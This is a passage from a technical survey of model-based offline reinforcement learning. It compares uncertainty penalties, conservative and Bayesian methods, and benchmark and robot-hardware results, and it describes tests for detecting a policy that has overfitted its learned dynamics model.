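The best $\lambda$ is 1.5, but this can't be determined from the model columns. Lowering $\lambda$ from 3 to 1.5 raises the model output by 6, the penalised output by 3 and the plant output by 1. Lowering it from 1.5 to 1 raises the model and penalised outputs by the same amounts but reduces the plant output by 1. An engineer who picked $\lambda$ to maximise either the model output or the penalised output would choose 0.

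The penalised output also exceeds the plant's output in every row, so the lower bound in the proof does not hold here. Even at a setting of 3, where the penalty is zero, the model's prediction is 0.33 too high. The penalty still works because it grows in roughly the same way as the error. Any $\lambda$ above 0.75 leads to a setting between 3 and 7, where the output is higher than 21, the best in the log. Too strong a penalty does little harm in this example, since the policy stays near the best recorded setting. It does far more harm in tasks where staying near safe, familiar states means doing nothing.

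### Ending the rollout instead

Kidambi and colleagues' *MOReL* (2020) appeared at about the same time as MOPO and replaces the gradual penalty with a hard cut-off. It divides states and actions into known and unknown. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes the altered model as

$$\hat P_{\text{p}}(s'\mid s,a)=\begin{cases}\text{HALT with certainty}&\text{if }(s,a)\text{ is unknown or }s=\text{HALT},\\ \hat P(s'\mid s,a)&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

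HALT is an artificial state that the policy can never leave, and reaching it brings a large negative reward, $-\kappa$. In theory, a state-action pair is unknown when the model's prediction is too far from the real dynamics. In practice, as He describes, the algorithm compares the predictions of several networks and calls a pair unknown when any two differ by more than a threshold. The abstract of *MOReL* states that the return in the altered model is approximately a lower bound on the real return. This also depends on the detector finding the model's errors.

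Yu and colleagues point out that a gradual penalty lets a policy take a few uncertain steps and then return to familiar conditions, while a cut-off ends the rollout at the first uncertain step. A turbine policy, for example, might have to pass through a rarely recorded load to reach a better one. But a cut-off also stops the model from simulating past a point where its predictions have become meaningless.

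The size of $\kappa$ matters most when all rewards are negative, as in the turbine example. If halting is penalised less than continuing to run, the optimised policy will steer towards unknown conditions to stop. One of the ANYmal policies similarly learned to end its rollouts early to avoid the penalty for disagreement.

The cut-off does not solve the tuning problem. In the valve example, the predicted output always rises with the setting, so the optimiser picks the highest setting that the threshold allows. Thresholds of 5, 7 and 9 give real outputs of 25, 21 and 9, but the predicted output is highest for the threshold of 9.

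### MOPO's results

Yu and colleagues compared MOPO with an unpenalised batch version of MBPO on 12 D4RL datasets. MOPO scored higher on 11 of them and averaged 36.7, against 23.5 for MBPO. This advantage comes partly from tuning, because MOPO had an extra setting to adjust to the final scores. Model-free methods often did better on the medium datasets, whose actions vary little. On Walker2d medium, for example, a model-free method that keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour scored 81.3, while MOPO scored 17.8.

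On Hopper medium-expert, the policy scored 23.7 with the penalty and 56.0 without it. A policy that imitated the recorded actions scored 111.9. Lu and colleagues later ran MOPO on this dataset in their own code and scored 24.9. They raised this to 105.8 using the same type of penalty with a $\lambda$ of about 39, rollouts of 43 steps and 12 networks. The original search had considered only $\lambda$ values of 1 and 5 for this dataset, so the low score was largely due to the settings.

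MOPO's more interesting results come from tasks that the recorded policy was never trained to do. Yu and colleagues took trajectories recorded while a simulated two-legged robot, the half-cheetah, learned to run. They recalculated the rewards to include a bonus for height, so that the new policy had to jump while running.

| Policy or data | Return on the jumping task |
|---|---|
| MOPO | 4,017 |
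| MOPO with the true prediction error as penalty | 3,819 |
| MOPO with ensemble disagreement as penalty | 3,577 |
| MBPO, unpenalised | 2,971 |
| Best logged episode | 1,809 |
| Best model-free method | 1,070 |
| MOPO with the penalty removed | −981 |

MOPO's return was more than twice that of the best episode in its log. It is harder to judge how much the penalty contributed, because the returns of the two unpenalised versions differ by almost 4,000. The returns of MOPO without a penalty had a standard deviation of 5,625 across six runs, so a few runs may account for much of that gap. Penalising the true prediction error worked no better than penalising the heuristic, which suggests that the quality of $u$ did not limit performance on this task.

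Yu and colleagues tested how far MOPO generalises using a simulated four-legged robot, the ant. The logged data came from an ant learning to run straight ahead, and the new reward favoured running at an angle. At 30°, MOPO scored 2,531, against 2,312 for the best logged episode and 14 for MBPO. At 45° it scored 2,571, below the best logged episode's 3,169. At 60° it scored 841, about the same as the average logged episode, and at 90° it scored −503, while the best logged episode scored 839. They conclude that MOPO cannot generalise when the new task lies completely outside the data.

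Later algorithms have beaten these scores. Jeong and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Bayesian Model-Based Value Expansion for Offline Policy Optimization*, report beating MOPO by 116.4% and MOReL by 23.2% on D4RL. But penalties like MOPO's remain in use. *MOBODY* (2025), for example, uses seven separately trained networks to estimate uncertainty, subtracts that estimate from the reward, and reports that this is enough for good performance.

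### How well penalties track the model's error

Since no estimator comes with a guarantee, its value depends on whether $u$ is large where the model is wrong. Lu and colleagues tested six candidates, all computed from the same ensemble. MOPO's predicted standard deviation and MOReL's largest difference between two networks were among them. Another was the total variance

$$u^2(s,a)=\frac1N\sum_i\sigma_i^2+\frac1N\sum_i\big(\mu_i-\bar\mu\big)^2,$$

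which adds the average randomness that the networks predict to the variance of their mean predictions $\mu_i$ around the overall mean $\bar\mu$. The square root of this quantity counted as a separate candidate. The remaining two compare the networks' full probability distributions.

Lu and colleagues first trained models on one D4RL dataset and measured the models' errors on other datasets from the same robot, recorded with different policies. In a second test, closer to the real problem, they trained policies in the model without any penalty and selected the five whose returns the model overestimated most. They then loaded the states and actions from these policies' rollouts into the physics simulator to see what would really have happened next. The table gives the rank correlation between each penalty and the squared prediction error, where 1 means identical order.

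| Penalty | HalfCheetah, other datasets | HalfCheetah, exploited rollouts | Hopper, other datasets | Hopper, exploited rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted standard deviation (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest pairwise difference (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Total standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
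| Divergence of one network from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The total standard deviation does best in every column, but only by a small margin over the estimators from MOPO and MOReL. The more important result is the drop on HalfCheetah from about 0.8 to 0.6 when the rollouts come from policies that exploit the model. An optimiser searches for states where the model is wrong and the penalty is low, so a test on ordinary data can overstate how well a penalty will limit this exploitation.

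The penalties detect prediction errors better than they detect unfamiliar data. Lu and colleagues paired steps from the 10% with the largest prediction errors with steps from the rest. The total standard deviation was higher for the high-error step about 90% of the time. When they ranked steps by distance from the nearest recorded state and action instead, the figure fell to 79%. This can be an advantage, because a model may predict correctly in places that the old controller never visited, and a penalty that stays low there lets the policy use them. Prediction errors did not always grow along these rollouts. They often appeared as spikes from which the rollout recovered, which helps explain why long rollouts worked well with a strong penalty.

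The size of the penalty matters as well as how it ranks states. The variance and the standard deviation rank states identically, since one is the square of the other. Yet in the search for the best settings, the variance never performed well on Hopper, while it brought large gains on HalfCheetah. Squaring makes the largest penalties much larger relative to the rest, which changes which risks are worth taking. Adding networks to MOPO's estimator also strengthens the penalty, even if $\lambda$ stays the same, because a maximum over more networks tends to be larger.

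Lu and colleagues also tried to avoid tuning $\lambda$ for every dataset by adjusting it during training to meet one fixed target, with 20-step rollouts and the total standard deviation as penalty. The average score was 49.0, about midway between the scores with MOPO's original settings and with settings tuned separately on each dataset. That score is probably the fairest guide to what an engineer without access to the real system could expect, although someone still has to choose the target. On a simulated hand trained from human and expert demonstrations, the penalised method mostly scored below a model-free one, even with separate tuning. On the expert data for a pen-turning task, it scored 50.6 and the model-free method scored 107.0.

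### Penalising uncertainty about value

A penalty on the predicted state ignores whether the disputed detail matters. If two networks disagree by a metre about a robot's position, and the reward depends only on its speed, the disagreement is harmless. A disagreement of a centimetre about the height of its foot may decide whether it trips. The quantity in the telescoping lemma is the error in next-state value, and Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Bellman Inconsistency for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, return to something close to it with MOBILE. For each network $\hat P_i$, their algorithm computes the target that the Q-function update would use, and takes the spread of these targets as its uncertainty:

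$$u(s,a)=\operatorname{std}_i\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'\sim\hat P_i}\,Q\big(s',\pi(s')\big)\Big].$$

The algorithm subtracts $\lambda u$ from the target. Sun and colleagues found this measure significantly closer to the true error in the target than the measures they compared it with, and MOBILE outperformed earlier methods on most tasks of D4RL and a second benchmark, NeoRL. The measure's weakness is its reliance on the learned Q-function to determine which differences between predictions matter. If the Q-function wrongly assigns the same value to a fall and a stumble, disagreement about which will happen adds nothing to the penalty.

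*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) combines MOBILE's penalty with a cut-off like MOReL's. It addresses systems that can jump between distinct outcomes, such as a foot that either grips or slips. A network trained on squared error predicts the average of the two outcomes, which may never happen, and ensemble members may disagree there even when the log has plenty of data. Fang and colleagues instead train a network to score each candidate next state with an energy, which is low for plausible outcomes and high for implausible ones. The algorithm searches for low-energy next states and cuts off the rollout if even the best one scores above a threshold. Otherwise, its penalty is the spread of Q-values across several such models. The update counts everything after a cut-off as worth zero, which is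 cautious only if continuing would normally earn a positive return.

Other recent work changes how the uncertainty estimate is produced or used. Because heuristic uncertainty estimates can be unreliable, *VIPO* (2026) trains the dynamics model to agree with value estimates learned from the data. *Evidential Latent World Models for Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning* estimates both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in a single pass through one network, which takes less computation than an ensemble, and limits uncertainty while planning. *WIMLE* (Aghabozorgi, Moazeni and colleagues, 2026) weights simulated transitions by their uncertainty and leaves the reward unchanged, though it is not specifically for batch learning. None of these methods provides the upper bound on the model's error that MOPO's proof requires.

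### A penalty sweep on a walking robot

Li and colleagues applied the penalty to legged robots in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (ICLR 2026). They used a later version of their world model, called RWM-U, and Singh has since audited the released model. The reward favours following a velocity command and penalises joint torque, jerky commands and unwanted contacts. The uncertainty penalty is $\lambda$ times the variance between the predictions of the model's five output layers.

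The training loop differs from MOPO's in two ways that matter for the penalty. Rollouts last 100 steps instead of one or five, so the disagreement can grow. The algorithm trains the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. In each of 2,500 iterations, it simulates 4,096 rollouts in parallel.

Li and colleagues then varied $\lambda$ and evaluated the resulting policies outside the model:

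| $\lambda$ | Training in the model | Behaviour under the evaluation dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | High reward | Unstable; the robot collides or fails to walk |
| 1 | Reward rises steadily, uncertainty stays under control | Walks well |
| 2 or more | Policy confined to low-uncertainty states | Stands still or barely moves |

The sweep reveals a problem that a single run at a low $\lambda$ would have hidden, because the training reward there looked excellent. As $\lambda$ falls from 2 to 1, the policy leaves the most familiar states and starts to walk, so the weaker penalty also helps on the evaluation dynamics. As $\lambda$ falls further, the model reward remains high but the evaluated performance collapses, because the policy is now earning its reward from the model's errors.

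The comparison needs at least a few evaluations outside the model. In the model alone, a lower $\lambda$ will usually bring more reward and more uncertainty whether or not the policy is improving, as the equal steps in the valve example show. If a plant's operator allows a few trials, it is more cautious to start with the strongest penalty, because this keeps the first policy closest to conditions where the model's predictions agree with one another. In the valve example, trials at $\lambda=10$, 3, 1.5 and 1 would give outputs of 22.1, 24, 25 and 24, and the engineer could stop at the first decline. This is riskier on a system as unstable as a walking robot, which may fall during the trial that reveals the decline.

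The value $\lambda=1$ does not carry over to other systems. A suitable value depends on the scale of the reward and on the disagreement, which in the released model is smaller than the error by a factor that changes along the rollout. Li and colleagues found 1 suitable for both ANYmal D and the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, but the two robots use the same type of model and share most of their reward terms.

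In simulation, they also compared the method with four others on a robot arm and the two walking robots, using random, medium, expert and mixed data. Methods without a penalty did reasonably well on the arm when the data covered the task, but led to collisions and falls on the walking robots. Their penalised method did best overall, most clearly on the two walking tasks. The original MOPO was competitive on the arm but much weaker at walking. MOPO also has a penalty, so its weakness at walking probably comes from how it trains the policy. Li and colleagues suspect its learned value function.

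### The hardware test

For the test on physical robots, Li and colleagues built a system that collects data with little supervision. An existing walking policy follows random velocity commands inside a rectangular safety area. Before each command, the system predicts where the robot would end up and draws another command if that point is outside the area. About an hour of walking produced roughly 200,000 transitions. The other data came from a simulator in which a policy was learning to walk under widely varied conditions.

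They trained dynamics models on different mixtures of the two sources, trained a policy in each model, and ran the policies on the real ANYmal D.

| Training data or comparison policy | Normalised score on the robot |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 simulated transitions | 0.82 ± 0.02 |
| 800,000 simulated, 200,000 real | 0.91 ± 0.03 |
| 600,000 simulated, 400,000 real | 0.78 ± 0.02 |
| 400,000 simulated, 600,000 real | 0.59 ± 0.04 |
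| Policy that collected the data | 0.79 ± 0.02 |
| Model-free policy trained online in a tuned simulator | 0.88 ± 0.01 |

The best mixture contained about one hour of real data. It produced a policy clearly better than the one that had collected the data, but only slightly better than the one trained in the tuned simulator. The penalty also mattered on hardware. The robots had unstable gaits and frequent collisions at $\lambda=0.2$, walked stably at $\lambda=1$, and stood still or made small, ineffective movements at $\lambda=2$.

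Four fifths of the data behind the best result came from a physics simulator, so the result does not show that an hour of recordings from a machine is enough. The policy did worse with more real data, and at 600,000 real transitions it scored well below the policy that had collected them. Li and colleagues attribute this to a lack of risky movements and failures in the real recordings, from which a model could learn what to avoid. A competent walking policy rarely gets into trouble, so it records few of them, while the simulated data do contain them. However, the total stayed at a million transitions, so adding real data meant removing simulated data, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. It is also unclear how the larger mixtures were assembled, since they contain two and three times as many real transitions as the collection run produced.

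The mixture result is a reason for a plant to be cautious about logs from regular operation. A penalty can discourage the policy from entering conditions that the log lacks, but it gives the model no information about what happens there. Li and colleagues recommend simulation as a safe way to get data on failures, but this helps only if a simulator that reproduces them already exists.

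## Alternatives to an uncertainty penalty

An uncertainty penalty relies on an estimate of the model's error, and this estimate can be far too small. Some alternatives keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, some lower the learned values of simulated actions, and others train the policy in the model where it performs worst, among those that fit the recorded data. Bayesian methods average over many plausible models, in some cases without any pessimism.

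### Keeping the policy near the data

A dynamics model usually predicts best in conditions where the controller that produced the recorded trajectories often operated. *Overcoming Model Bias for Robust Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler, 2020) presents MOOSE, an algorithm that uses this by penalising the policy for leaving those conditions, whether or not the dynamics models disagree outside them.

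MOOSE first trains a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a short code and reconstructs it from that code. The network receives a state and an action and has to reproduce the action. It does this well for combinations that are common in the log and badly for unusual ones, so its error indicates how unfamiliar a simulated step is. The policy then maximises

$$w\,\hat R(\pi)-(1-w)\,\mathbb E_{\text{model}}\Big[\sum_t\|a_t-\tilde a_t\|^2\Big],$$

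where $\hat R(\pi)$ is the estimated return over a 100-step rollout, $a_t$ the policy's action and $\tilde a_t$ its reconstruction. A small $w$ keeps the policy close to the log. Swazinna (2023), in *Policy Regularization for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, set $w$ to 0.01 because there was no way to tune it without the real system. MOOSE also includes some pessimism, since $\hat R$ lies halfway between the mean and the lowest return predicted by four models.

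MOOSE uses no value function, so it cannot have inflated values at edge-of-reach states. But it leaves out all rewards after step 100. Those later steps would carry about 5% of the total weight with a discount factor of 0.97, and 37% with 0.99.

Its successor, WSBC (weight space behaviour constraining), restricts the policy's weights instead of its actions. A small network first learns to imitate the old controller, which gives it weights $\psi$. The algorithm then searches for a better policy of the same shape, with weights $\theta$, inside a narrow box around the imitation:

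$$\max_\theta\ \hat R(\pi_\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad|\theta_i-\psi_i|\le d\ \text{ for every weight } i.$$

The search uses a swarm of 200 candidate policies. In each round, every candidate moves towards the best weights that it and its neighbours have found so far. If a weight leaves the box, the algorithm moves it back to the edge. The search needs no derivatives, which can explode or vanish over long rollouts, but it works only for small networks. It also assumes that policies with similar weights behave similarly.

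Swazinna tested both methods on the Industrial Benchmark, the simulated plant that Hein and colleagues used. Its controller has to limit both consumption and fatigue. The 16 logs of 100,000 transitions each came from three controllers of different quality, with varying shares of their actions replaced by random ones. The table shows six of these logs. Each entry is the 10th-percentile return among late-training policies from five runs, because an engineer with only a log cannot pick out the best policy. Returns are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

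| Controller | Random actions | MOPO | MOReL | Best model-free method | MOOSE | WSBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | None | −124 | −144 | −266 | −322 | −134 |
| Bad | 40% | −140 | −327 | −129 | −109 | −102 |
| Mediocre | None | −102 | −122 | −79.7 | −83.0 | −71.1 |
| Mediocre | 60% | −86.1 | −327 | −74.3 | −70.5 | −243.1 |
| None | 100% | −105 | −327 | −65.4 | −64.3 | −63.8 |
| Optimised | None | −126 | −279 | −60.1 | −59.7 | −60.2 |

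Before WSBC was added to the comparison, MOOSE had the best result on 9 of the 16 logs. WSBC then had the best result on 11. The first row shows the main drawback of staying near the data. When the controller was bad and never varied its actions, MOOSE stayed close to its behaviour and scored −322, while MOPO moved away from it and scored −124. WSBC's score of −243.1 is an isolated failure, since it scored −68.8 and −62.9 on the logs with 40% and 80% random actions, but an engineer with only that one log would have had no warning of it.

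MOPO and MOReL may have done badly partly because of their settings. Swazinna ran them with standard settings and shorter training, and suspects that MOReL's detector ended rollouts too late on this plant. Lu and colleagues showed that different settings can completely change the outcome for MOPO.

This kind of restraint suits a plant whose controller is already decent and whose operator mainly wants to avoid doing worse. Swazinna's third algorithm, LION, lets the operator adjust the restraint's strength after training. It trains a single policy that takes the desired closeness to the old controller as an input, so the operator can start with the old behaviour and move away from it gradually.

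### Lowering the values of simulated actions

COMBO, which Yu, Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2021, leaves the simulated rewards unchanged and makes the Q-function pessimistic. It adds a term to the loss that trains the Q-function:

$$\beta\,\Big(\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\text{model}}\big[Q(s,a)\big]-\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big).$$

Minimising this term lowers the values of the states and actions that the policy reaches in rollouts and raises the values of those in the log. The two effects largely cancel where the rollouts resemble the log. Elsewhere, the simulated actions receive lower values than their predicted rewards imply, so the policy is less likely to choose them.

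COMBO needs no estimate of the model's error, so it is worth considering if ensemble disagreement correlates poorly with the model's errors on held-out trajectories. But its extra term is the same whether the model's prediction is right or wrong, so it can also discourage improvements that the model predicted correctly. In a comparison by Ni and colleagues, COMBO averaged 66.8 on 12 D4RL datasets, against 80.0 for MOBILE, which penalises disagreement about value.

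### Training in the worst plausible model

RAMBO, which Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes introduced in 2022, treats training as a game between the policy and the dynamics model. Let $J(\pi,m)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ in model $m$, and let $\mathcal M_{\mathcal D}$ be the set of models that fit the log. The objective is

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{m\in\mathcal M_{\mathcal D}} J(\pi,m).$$

The algorithm alternates between improving the policy in the current model and changing the model to lower the policy's value. During the model update, a second term in the loss keeps the model's predictions close to the recorded transitions. If a model error that the recorded data do not support has been raising the policy's value, the model update can remove that increase.

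If the real dynamics belong to $\mathcal M_{\mathcal D}$, the policy's lowest return under any model in that set is a lower bound on its real return. Using this lowest return as the objective gives a lower bound, as in MOPO, without a separate uncertainty estimate.

The policy's caution depends on which models the set contains. In the valve example, if any curve through the three recorded points counts as plausible, some curves predict terrible output at every setting outside the log. The best worst-case choice is then 3, the highest-yielding recorded setting, with an output of 21. If only quadratic curves count, exactly one passes through the same three points. That curve is the plant's true formula, so the policy chooses the best setting, 5, with an output of 25.

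Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, criticise the worst-case objective as too conservative, but RAMBO's results in their comparison on 18 D4RL datasets are mixed. RAMBO had the best score on HalfCheetah medium, 77.9, but scored only 1.6 on Walker2d expert, which was recorded from an expert policy. Too much caution would normally keep the policy close to the expert's behaviour, which would have scored about 100. Unstable training or a poor model is a more likely cause of the low score, although the comparison does not test this. Another model-based method scored 5.5 on the same dataset, and recordings of expert walking probably contain few falls for a model to learn from.

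RAMBO did much better than MOPO and COMBO on a simulated task of selling a currency whose exchange rate fluctuates randomly, scoring 99.6 compared with 64.7 for MOPO and 55.0 for COMBO. RAMBO is therefore most attractive when the engineer can describe which models are plausible and test the policy before relying on it.

### Averaging over plausible models

Ni and colleagues remove pessimism from the objective altogether. Their algorithm, NEUBAY (short for "neutral Bayesian"), treats the real dynamics as unknown and assigns a probability to each model that could explain the log. This distribution, written $\mathbb P_{\mathcal D}$, is called the posterior. The policy maximises its average return over the posterior:

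$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_{m\sim\mathbb P_{\mathcal D}}\big[J(\pi,m)\big].$$

In practice, an ensemble of 100 equally weighted networks approximates the posterior. An average over models is never lower than the minimum over the same models, so this objective is less pessimistic than RAMBO's.

Ni and colleagues illustrate the difference with a two-armed bandit, a choice between two arms that each give a reward of 1 or 0. The log contains only pulls of the first arm, which gives a reward of 1 half the time. The networks' predictions are close for that arm but differ roughly ten times as much for the second. With a large enough uncertainty penalty, the policy always pulls the first arm, however good the second one is. Without a penalty, the policy tries the second arm briefly when deployed and then keeps to whichever arm gives more reward.

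The possible loss from trying the second arm can be small compared with the possible gain. Over 100 pulls, the first arm earns 50 on average. If the second arm pays 90% of the time, a policy that tries it and stays with it earns about 90. If the second arm pays only 10% of the time, a policy that tries it ten times and then returns to the first arm earns about 46.

This strategy requires memory because the right choice depends on the rewards from earlier pulls. NEUBAY's policy is therefore a recurrent network that receives the whole history of states, actions and rewards.

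Without a penalty, short rollouts lead to inflated value estimates, so NEUBAY lets rollouts run for as long as the model seems reliable. It ends a rollout only when the ensemble disagreement exceeds the highest value found in the log. Unlike MOReL's cut-off, this adds no negative reward, and the Q-function still estimates the value of what would have followed. NEUBAY also normalises the signals inside each network, which limits how far the predicted state can move in one step, so its distance from the starting point can grow at most in proportion to the number of steps. This prevents runaway growth in long rollouts, but the predictions can still be wrong.

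On the 12 D4RL datasets, NEUBAY averaged 80.1, against 83.6 for VIPO, the best conservative method in the comparison. The gap was wider on nine datasets from the NeoRL benchmark, where NEUBAY scored 64.7 and VIPO 73.3. It was also wider on six tasks in which a simulated ant must find its way through a maze, where NEUBAY scored 28.8 and the best conservative model-based method 64.9. NEUBAY's results, like many benchmark results, depend on settings tuned in the test environment.

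The table shows the results when Ni and colleagues changed one part of the algorithm at a time. The hand and maze columns include only the tasks on which NEUBAY scored above zero.

| Version | D4RL robots | NeoRL robots | Simulated hand | Ant in a maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEUBAY | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| Rollouts cut early | 22.5 | 16.7 | 1.9 | 32.7 |
| Weak uncertainty penalty | 79.8 | 61.5 | 33.7 | 5.0 |
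| Strong uncertainty penalty | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |
| Policy without memory | 75.8 | 66.8 | 36.4 | 1.3 |
| 5 networks instead of 100 | 65.9 | 59.8 | 32.6 | 28.8 |

In the second row, rollouts ended as soon as disagreement exceeded its 90th percentile in the log. The average D4RL score fell from 80.1 to 22.5, and the Q-values rose far above the returns the policies earned. Removing the penalty therefore works only with long rollouts.

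Memory mattered less than the bandit example suggests. Without it, NEUBAY's average score fell by only about four points on D4RL and rose slightly on NeoRL, so most of its success on walking robots cannot come from adapting during deployment. On the maze tasks, however, performance almost disappeared without memory.

The penalty's effect also varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. Adding a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8 on Hopper medium and from 24.5 to 48.2 on Hopper random, but each dataset needed a different penalty strength. Strong penalties significantly reduced performance on six of the eight low-quality datasets tested, and even a weak one ruined the maze results. NEUBAY's results also varied widely between runs. Its average of 106.4 on Walker2d medium was the best in the comparison, but the standard deviation was 23.0, which matters to an engineer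 who plans to deploy a policy from a single run.

### Other Bayesian methods of 2026

A Bayesian method can also be pessimistic. PhyB, the algorithm that Lin, Wang and Zheng propose, falls between RAMBO's worst case and NEUBAY's average. For each update, it draws ten dynamics models from a larger pool and computes the value $q_i$ that each one predicts for the next state. It keeps the five lowest values and averages them with weights

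$$\alpha_i\propto e^{-q_i/\eta}.$$

A small $\eta$ puts most of the weight on the worst models, while a large $\eta$ weights all five almost equally. The algorithm also limits how much the policy can change in each update. In the HalfCheetah experiments, PhyB's predicted return stayed slightly below the real return throughout training, as a cautious estimate should.

*Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents PSPO, which does not subtract an uncertainty penalty. PSPO weights each dynamics model by how well its predictions agree with the current Q-function, then samples models according to these weights. The predicted return stayed above the real return while the real return improved almost steadily.

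Although Lin, Zhang and colleagues call PSPO pessimism-free, its objective penalises actions that differ from those of the behaviour policy, much as MOOSE's does. Removing this penalty lowered the score on all 18 datasets, by between 4.7% and 78.6%. The weighting is also risky because, if the Q-function is inflated, a model that predicts equally inflated values gains weight. On the HalfCheetah logs, the weights were so concentrated that the ten models were equivalent to about one or two.

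PSPO averaged 91.2 on the 18 D4RL datasets and PhyB averaged 91.0, although one method overestimates returns and the other underestimates them. At least on these benchmarks, a good policy does not seem to require a pessimistic return estimate, provided that something else limits what the policy can exploit.

### The dispute over pessimism

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the theoretical case for pessimism. Overrating uncertain actions helps an online learner, which tries them and learns from the results, but a batch learner can't correct its estimates this way. In the theory Chen and colleagues present, a batch learner therefore ranks actions by a lower confidence bound, which is an estimate minus a margin that shrinks with more data.

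An example with two actions shows how an uncertainty penalty can help or hurt. The first action is better, but the second has only one noisy record out of 1,000, so choosing the higher recorded average picks the wrong action about 16% of the time. Subtracting $2/\sqrt n$ from each average, where $n$ is the action's number of records, lowers the first average by 0.06 and the second by 2, which reduces the chance of a wrong choice to about 0.2%. But if the second action were better, with an average reward of 2 against the first action's 1, it would be chosen 84% of the time using the plain averages and only 17% of the time using the penalized ones.

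Whether pessimism helps therefore depends on how likely good behavior is to be missing from the log. Ni and colleagues find that NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 datasets with medium quality and moderate coverage, but only 3 of 15 with medium quality and narrow coverage. They recommend it for poor data or moderate coverage when the policy can adapt after deployment. For safety-critical systems, they suggest restoring the penalty.

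Lin, Wang and Zheng reach nearly the opposite conclusion about data quality, that training should be more pessimistic when the data are poorer. Their evidence is stronger for good data, where making PhyB less pessimistic improved its scores on all three expert datasets by 1.1% to 4.8%. On the three random datasets, making it more pessimistic raised one score by 3.0%, left one almost unchanged and lowered the third by 4.8%. These changes in score are small, and PhyB is always somewhat pessimistic, so they do not contradict the larger differences found with NEUBAY.

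The amount of pessimism may also matter less than where it is applied. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, study policies that must work in new situations related to the training ones by symmetry, such as a robot arm mounted at a different angle. They prove, for very wide neural networks and under strict assumptions, that even extreme pessimism need not hurt if it is applied equally to equivalent situations. Uneven pessimism can do much worse, even when it is mild. Suppose a plant has two identical pumps and the log mostly covers one of them. A penalty based on the log would discourage actions on the second pump that it allows on the first. The engineer can reduce this problem by training the policy to act the same way in equivalent situations.

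Before choosing a method, an engineer can check how much the old controller varied its actions. Swazinna fitted a network that predicts the spread of the logged actions in each state, then averaged that spread over the log. On the 11 Industrial Benchmark logs that did not come from the bad controller, this average had a rank correlation of 0.83 with how far learning improved on the log's average return. Part of this correlation arises because random actions lower the log's average return. A controller can also vary its actions without ever trying the useful ones.

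The choice between neutrality and pessimism also depends on what the operator will tolerate after training. The argument for neutrality assumes that a bad trial does little harm and that the policy can recover from it. In the bandit, a bad pull loses at most one reward, but on a turbine, one unfamiliar setting could damage the machine. The case for pessimism is therefore clearest when the log is narrow and comes from a good controller. Neutrality is more useful when the old controller is poor and the system has limits that make brief experiments safe.

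| Method | What it restrains | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| MOOSE | Unfamiliar states and actions | Stays close to a bad controller |
| WSBC | Distance from the imitated controller's weights | A small change in weights changes behaviour sharply |
| COMBO | Q-values of simulated actions | Undervalues improvements that the model predicted correctly |
| RAMBO | Return in the worst model that fits the log | Too cautious if the set of models is too wide; poor results on some narrow logs |
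| PhyB | Value predicted by the more pessimistic models | Loses performance on good data if too pessimistic |
| PSPO | Distance from the behaviour policy | Can favour models that confirm an inflated Q-function |
| NEUBAY | Rollouts beyond the uncertainty seen in the log | Inflated values if rollouts end early; weak on narrow data |

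## Testing whether the policy has overfitted the model

A high return in the model does not prove that the policy will work on the real system, whichever restraint an engineer chooses. Tests range from checks inside the model to trials on the real system. Tests that don't use the real system can reveal a bad policy, but they cannot establish that a policy is good, because they all depend on what the log contains.

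### Recording both returns during training

When a policy overfits its model, the model return keeps rising during training while the real return levels off or falls. To detect this, the engineer needs both returns at several points in training, not a single score at the end. In the penalty sweep on ANYmal D, for example, only tests outside the model separated the good policies from those that exploited it. A growing gap between the two returns is not reason enough to stop training, since in the valve example it grows from 0.3 to 8.3 while the return on the plant is still improving. A constant gap would not affect comparisons between checkpoints, because it would raise every model return by the same amount.

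The engineer should choose the checkpoints before training, for example one after every 5% of the planned updates, and save the policy at each. Every score should use the same starting conditions, number of steps and reward formula, with exploration noise switched off. If the algorithm subtracts an uncertainty penalty, the engineer should record it separately and compare the returns without it. Rewards from short training rollouts cannot replace these scores, because five steps from a logged state do not show how a full run would end.

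Estimating returns in the learned model takes only computing time, so the engineer can run hundreds of rollouts for every checkpoint. Real trials may be feasible for only three or four checkpoints, which can be spread over training. If no real trials are possible, the engineer can use the return in a second model instead of the real return, but it may keep rising because the policy exploits errors that both models share.

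### Uncertainty along the policy's own rollouts

The easiest test uses the ensemble the engineer already has. The engineer runs the finished policy in the model, records the ensemble disagreement at every step, and compares it with the disagreement on held-out trajectories. A convenient threshold is the 99th percentile of disagreement on the held-out steps. A policy that behaves like the old controller should exceed it on about 1% of steps. If a policy exceeds it on 40%, much of its model return comes from conditions that the log hardly covers.

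A percentile of the disagreement within the log is a safer threshold for a test than the maximum, which NEUBAY uses to end rollouts. Ni and colleagues found that in most logs, disagreement is far higher at a few steps than at the rest, so a single odd record can determine the maximum.

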